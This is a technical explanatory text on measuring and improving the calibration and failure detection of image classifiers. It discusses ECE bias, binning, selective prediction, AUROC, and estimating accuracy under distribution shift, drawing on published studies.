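Even a perfectly calibrated network gets an ECE above zero on average, because the accuracy in each bin varies by chance. ECE averages the absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy, so gaps in opposite directions don't cancel. A test set of 1,000 images split equally into 15 bins has about 67 images per bin. If the confidences are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a perfectly calibrated network gets an average ECE of about 0.04 on a test set of this size, and about 0.012 with 10,000 images.

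Chance adds less to the measured ECE when most confidences are close to 1. Suppose a perfectly calibrated network gives 9,000 of 10,000 test images a confidence of about 0.99 and spreads the rest over nine lower bins. Its expected ECE is about 0.4%. The ResNet-110 that Guo and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 had an ECE of 0.83% after temperature scaling, so chance may account for a good part of it. The 16.53% they measured on CIFAR-100 before scaling is too large to be explained by chance.

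Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, studied this bias by fitting smooth curves to the outputs of ten real networks and generating simulated predictions from the curves. They could then calculate the true root-mean-square calibration error and compare it with the measured one. The usual estimate, with 15 bins of equal width, was most biased for perfectly calibrated networks, so as recalibration methods improve, it becomes harder to measure how good they are.

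In another simulation, they measured how many labelled images a test with a 5% false alarm rate needs to detect miscalibration. Detecting an error of 2 percentage points took more than 10,000 images. With fewer than 500, the test reliably detected only errors above 10 points. The breast ultrasound dataset that Hekler and colleagues used has 780 images, including those for training, so a network's confidence could be off by several points on it without anyone noticing.

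Noise also affects training methods that penalise the calibration error of each batch of images. Roelofs and colleagues consider such penalties questionable for batches of fewer than about 1,000 images, but some researchers use batches of 128.

### Bins can hide errors

Grouping predictions can also make the measured error too low. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, give an extreme example with 1,000 predictions. A network gives 450 answers a confidence of 0.52 and gets all of them wrong. It gives the other 550 a confidence of 0.58 and gets all of them right. Both groups fall into the bin from 0.5 to 0.6, where average confidence is 0.553 and accuracy is 0.55, so the ECE is 0.003. With a separate bin for each group, it would be

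$$0.45 \times 0.52 + 0.55 \times 0.42 = 0.465$$

Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that with unlimited data, grouping predictions into bins cannot raise the measured error. They also tested a VGG16 network that classified 64.3% of ImageNet images correctly. They recalibrated it on 20,000 validation images, used 5,000 more to set the bin edges and measured its calibration on the remaining 25,000. With 15 bins the root-mean-square error was about 0.02, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice as high. Temperature scaling also produces a continuous range of confidences, so its published results have the same problem.

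Using more bins isn't a complete solution, because each bin then contains fewer images and its chance gap grows. Kumar and colleagues recommend an estimate from weather forecasting that subtracts the expected effect of chance from each squared gap:

$$\sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n}\left[\left(\text{conf}_m - \text{acc}_m\right)^2 - \frac{\text{acc}_m(1-\text{acc}_m)}{n_m - 1}\right]$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of images in bin $m$. For a bin of 67 images with an accuracy of 0.8, the correction is 0.0024, which is the average squared gap that chance produces in such a bin. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with this correction, the number of labelled images needed for a good estimate grows with the square root of the number of bins rather than with the number of bins itself.

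Roelofs and colleagues found that this correction worked well for perfectly calibrated networks. For networks with realistic errors, they got better results by increasing the number of bins until accuracy no longer rose from each bin to the next. In both cases, bins with equal numbers of images gave less biased estimates than the usual equal-width bins, which put most CIFAR-10 images into the top bin and leave the others nearly empty.

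### Different measures, different winners

Bias in a measure of calibration error matters more because reasonable measures can rank recalibration methods differently. Nixon and colleagues compared eight methods on one Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, using 32 measures of calibration error. Standard ECE ranked temperature scaling first and isotonic regression fifth. With equally filled bins and no other change, isotonic regression came second and temperature scaling fifth. A ranking doesn't show how large the differences are, so some of these methods may have been practically tied. Still, choosing a recalibration method because it came first in a single table of ECEs would be risky.

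The choice of measure can also favour methods that resemble it. Histogram binning sorts predictions into bins by confidence and replaces each confidence with the bin's accuracy on held-out images. On ImageNet, it cut the ECE from 0.067 to 0.015. When Nixon and colleagues instead averaged the errors calculated separately for each class, the average fell only from 0.224 to 0.181. A version that fits separate bins for each class lowered this per-class error further, to 0.156, but raised the ECE to 0.083.

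Much of the per-class error may be noise, though, because ImageNet's validation set has only 50 images per class. If those are split evenly among 15 bins, each bin has three or four images, and at a confidence of 0.8, chance alone creates a gap of about 0.17 between confidence and accuracy. The per-class figures are therefore stronger evidence of disagreement between the measures than of a large error within each class after histogram binning.

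Roelofs and colleagues tested how often ECE leads to the right choice of recalibration method. For each of their ten networks, they used the fitted curves to estimate whether histogram binning, isotonic regression or temperature scaling was best. Choosing the method with the lowest standard ECE gave the same answer for three networks, about what a random choice among the three methods would achieve. Using their own measure instead gave the same answer for seven. Ten networks are a small sample, and the best method was only estimated, but the result is a good reason to doubt comparisons between methods whose ECEs are close.

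Roschewitz and colleagues also reported the Brier score, which needs no bins but also rewards accuracy.

### Calibrated but useless

Confidence can be calibrated without helping to separate right answers from wrong ones, as with the earlier network that gave all ten classes a probability of 0.10. If a network is right on 76% of images and reports a confidence of 0.76 on every one, its ECE is zero, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check.

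*What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) compares two hypothetical models that predict whether a share price will rise, fall or stay the same. Model A is right 95% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.95, so its ECE is zero. Model B is right only 40% of the time and gives its right answers a confidence of 0.6 and its wrong ones 0.4, so its ECE is 0.4. Yet an investor using Model B would never lose money if they ignored every answer with confidence 0.4, while an investor using Model A couldn't tell which one in 20 answers was wrong.

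Isotonic regression can easily repair Model B's calibration by learning from labelled examples to replace 0.6 with 1 and 0.4 with 0. Model A gives all its answers the same confidence, so no recalibration of that confidence can separate the right ones from the wrong ones. A high ECE can therefore be a smaller problem than poor separation if suitable labelled examples are available.

### Answering only when confident

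In selective classification, a network classifies an image only when its confidence exceeds a threshold, and otherwise leaves the image to a person. Coverage is the share of images it classifies, and selective risk is its error rate on those images. Galil and colleagues give the example of a ResNet-18 that misclassifies about 5% of all CIFAR-10 images. When it classifies only the 80% on which it is most confident, its error rate falls to about 0.5%.

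AUROC here is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose a network gives three right answers confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong answers 0.7 and 0.5. The right answer has the higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so the AUROC is 83%. In the share-price example, Model A scores 50%, the same as guessing, and Model B scores 100%.

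AUROC doesn't depend on the overall error rate. This helps when comparing networks of different accuracy, but it can also mislead. If a change in training adds some mistakes with very low confidence, AUROC rises although the network has become worse. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, therefore prefer the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), for which lower values are better. AURC is the selective risk averaged over all thresholds, so it depends on both how many mistakes the network makes and how well low confidence identifies them.

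### The record of 523 ImageNet classifiers

Galil and colleagues calculated AUROC, ECE and selective risk for 523 ImageNet classifiers from two public collections. Networks with lower ECE tended to have higher AUROC, but the relation was loose, with a rank correlation of −0.44 (−1 would mean that the two measures ranked the networks in the same order, from best to worst). The correlation also varied by family. It was −0.74 among 33 ResNets but +0.76 among 28 models of a transformer family called XCiT, so the better calibrated XCiTs were usually worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

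Overall accuracy did not reliably predict selective risk, which is the error rate on the images a network is confident enough to answer. EfficientNet-V2-XL, a large convolutional network, was more accurate overall than the small ViT-B/32-SAM. But no confidence threshold raised EfficientNet-V2-XL's accuracy above 95%, because too many of its most confident answers were wrong. ViT-B/32-SAM exceeded 95% whenever it answered fewer than half of the images. The best ViT reached 99% accuracy while answering 47% of the images, and no network outside the ViT family could answer more than 30% at that accuracy.

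Only ViTs trained with certain recipes had the advantage, and Galil and colleagues found no setting that clearly explained it. Some of these ViTs had no pretraining, so a large pretraining dataset isn't necessary. Label smoothing could plausibly have hurt the weaker networks, since Xia and colleagues found that it puts wrong answers among the most confident ones, but this comparison didn't isolate its effect.

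Galil and colleagues found that distillation, which trains one network to imitate another, improved AUROC and ECE more than any other training method they tested. They compared pairs of models that differed only in training method, so this is stronger evidence than a ranking of published models. The imitating network often did better than its teacher on both measures, and nobody has a good explanation for that.

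Galil and colleagues found that using dropout at test time consistently lowered AUROC on ordinary images. Ovadia and colleagues had found that it improved calibration on corrupted images, so the same method can help with one problem and worsen the other. Galil and colleagues also scored confidence differently, using the entropy of the averaged predictions.

### Better calibration, worse separation

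*Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) gives stronger evidence of a conflict. The researchers trained four kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with methods that earlier papers had recommended for calibration, and repeated each run three times. The table shows some of their CIFAR-10 results, with their own method in the last row for each network.

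| Network | Training | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | Ordinary | 4.14% | 90.8% |
| ResNet-110 | Mixup | 2.97% | 86.9% |
| ResNet-110 | Focal loss | 1.60% | 90.7% |
| ResNet-110 | Flat minima | 0.50% | 93.8% |
| DenseNet | Ordinary | 2.96% | 92.9% |
| DenseNet | Mixup | 1.39% | 91.2% |
| DenseNet | Focal loss | 1.36% | 92.3% |
| DenseNet | Flat minima | 0.52% | 94.9% |

Mixup lowered both ECE and AUROC. Focal loss cut ECE by more than half and left AUROC almost unchanged or slightly lower. Label smoothing lowered AUROC the most on all four networks. The drops were smaller on CIFAR-100, where mixup lowered the ResNet-110's AUROC by only one point. AUROC fell similarly for a ResNet-18 on ImageNet.

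Zhu and colleagues explain that methods such as mixup and label smoothing lower confidence on right answers as well as wrong ones. With these two methods, the ResNet-110's overall ECE improved, but its right answers became underconfident, and their confidence overlapped more with that of the wrong ones. ECE is lowest when accuracy matches confidence at each confidence level, while AUROC is highest when every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. A network could in principle achieve both by giving its right answers confidence close to 1 and its wrong ones very low confidence.

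Their own method shows that both can improve in practice. It combines two ways of finding "flat minima", which are weights that can change slightly without much effect on the training loss. Stochastic weight averaging averages the network's weights from several points in training. Sharpness-aware minimisation searches for the small change to the weights that raises the loss most, then trains the network to keep the loss low after that change. The idea is that small changes in the weights can't easily overturn an answer with a large margin, so flat minima should give right answers larger margins than wrong ones. This is only an intuition, but the method raised AUROC for every network they tested on both CIFAR datasets.

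It also prevented a problem late in training, when the ordinary ResNet-110's AUROC fell from its peak while its accuracy was still rising. Test loss worsened in a similar way in Guo and colleagues' training run. Stopping early would have kept the better AUROC but lowered accuracy.

Galil and colleagues found that temperature scaling usually raised AUROC, whereas Zhu and colleagues found that it lowered AUROC slightly and that even a temperature chosen on the test images brought almost no benefit. The fitted temperatures may explain the difference. In Galil's larger study, the networks that benefited mostly had temperatures below 1, and those with temperatures above 1 tended to get worse. Zhu's CIFAR networks learned from hard labels and were probably overconfident, so they would have needed temperatures above 1.

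### Finding mistakes on shifted images

Confidence is less useful for separating right answers from wrong ones on shifted images. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the AUROC of the ordinary ResNet-110 was 79.5%, 11 points lower than on clean ones. With flat minima, it was 84.7%. A confidence threshold chosen on clean images would therefore let through more mistakes on shifted images, because the network makes more of them and they are harder to detect from its confidence.

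Jaeger and colleagues tested whether any other score identifies mistakes better than plain confidence. They used six datasets and tested on corrupted images, new varieties of known classes and images of unseen classes. The scores came from several fields whose researchers seldom compare methods, and they included detectors of unseen classes and extra network outputs trained to predict mistakes. The table compares plain confidence with the Mahalanobis method on a ViT pretrained on ImageNet, using AURC, the average error rate among accepted answers.

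| Test images | Plain confidence | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs, familiar varieties | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Everyday photographs, new varieties | 10.5% | 15.9% |
| Tissue slides from other hospitals | 6.3% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| House numbers, including unseen digits | 14.7% | 12.4% |

The Mahalanobis method was better only when the test included unseen classes. Jaeger and colleagues left misclassified familiar images out of those tests, which suits a detector of unfamiliar images. In all the other kinds of test, plain confidence, with or without dropout, was the best score or close to it. Zhu and colleagues likewise found in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* that popular detectors of unseen classes don't reliably beat plain confidence at finding mistakes.

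Plain confidence is not good enough, even though it is the best available score. The ViT's error rate among accepted answers was about 50 times as high with new varieties of the everyday classes as with familiar ones. The true increase may be larger, because these photographs come from ImageNet and the ViT may have seen the "new" varieties in pretraining. For a smaller convolutional network, the error rate among accepted answers rose from 0.8% to 17.5%.

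Rounding error can account for part of the apparent weakness of confidence. Computers usually store numbers with 32 bits, which can't represent values extremely close to 1. With two classes, a confidence rounds to exactly 1 once the logits differ by about 17. On CIFAR-10 this happened to 82% of the ViT's predictions, so confidence could no longer rank them. Switching to 64-bit numbers raised the same network's AUROC from 85.9% to 94.9%. Jaeger and colleagues recommend using 64 bits or dividing the logits by a temperature before applying softmax. Without one of these fixes, a new score may appear better than confidence only because it avoids the rounding error.

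### Estimating accuracy without labels

If a network were calibrated on new images, its average confidence would equal its accuracy on them, and a hospital could estimate a classifier's accuracy on images from a new scanner without labelling any. But distribution shift usually makes networks overconfident, so their average confidence overestimates their accuracy. For the temperature-scaled ResNet-50 in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, which was overconfident at every level of confidence on new varieties, average confidence would have overstated accuracy by 17.8 percentage points.

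Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, use the change in average confidence instead. In its simplest form, their method assumes that accuracy falls by as much as confidence:

$$\text{estimated accuracy}_{\text{new}} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{old}} - \left(\text{confidence}_{\text{old}} - \text{confidence}_{\text{new}}\right)$$

If a network has an accuracy of 0.76 and an average confidence of 0.83 on old images, and its confidence falls to 0.70 on new ones, the estimate is 0.63. Subtracting the true accuracy on the new images from both sides shows how wrong this can be:

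$$\text{error} = \left(\text{confidence}_{\text{new}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{new}}\right) - \left(\text{confidence}_{\text{old}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{old}}\right)$$

The estimate's error is the change in overconfidence, so the estimate can be good even for a badly calibrated network, whether overconfident or underconfident, as long as the shift doesn't change its miscalibration. For the newer and older models that Hekler and colleagues tested on ImageNetV2, the estimate would probably have been only a few points too high. For the ResNet-50 on new varieties, it would have been at least 16 points too high.

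A more flexible version learns from examples how much accuracy falls for each point that confidence falls. In the invented fog example, with a temperature of 2, light fog lowered accuracy by 13 points and confidence by 3. Heavy fog lowered confidence by 6 points, so the same ratio predicts an accuracy of 0.62, while the simpler formula predicts 0.82. The true accuracy is 0.60.

Guillory and colleagues learned this relation from artificially corrupted ImageNet images and applied it to natural shifts, including ImageNetV2, video frames, drawings and sketches. They used many networks, from AlexNet to ones trained with AugMix. Accuracy averaged 23 points lower on the natural shifts than on ordinary ImageNet images. Statistical distances between the features of old and new images predicted accuracy fairly well on corrupted images, but did worse than average confidence on natural shifts. The difference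 in confidence outperformed every other method and cut the prediction error by more than 46% on several of the harder datasets.

In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) estimate a network's accuracy on new images by counting the confident ones instead of averaging their confidence. They use labelled old images to set a confidence threshold, chosen so that the share of images above it equals the network's accuracy. If the network gets 760 of 1,000 old images right, the threshold is the value that 760 of them exceed. If only 580 of 1,000 new images exceed it, the estimated accuracy is 58%. The estimate depends only on the order of the confidences, so the network doesn't have to be calibrated. Across corrupted images, repeated datasets and new varieties of known classes, the method's estimates were two to four times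 as accurate as those of earlier methods.

No method of this kind can work for every shift. As with recalibration without new labels, the problem is that identical images can have different labels at two sites, which gives the network a different accuracy at each. Any estimate therefore depends on an assumption about the shift. Guillory and colleagues assume that accuracy and confidence fall together on natural shifts as they do on artificial corruptions. Garg and colleagues assume that the share of images below the threshold still matches the share of mistakes.

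Labels from the new source avoid the need for such assumptions, and measuring accuracy takes fewer labels than measuring calibration. If a network is right on 60% of the new images, a random sample of 400 labelled images gives its accuracy with a standard error of about 2.4 points. The same sample is too small to reliably detect a calibration error of 5 points. It can still be enough for recalibration, because methods that fit only a few numbers need very few labelled examples, as Kumar and colleagues point out.
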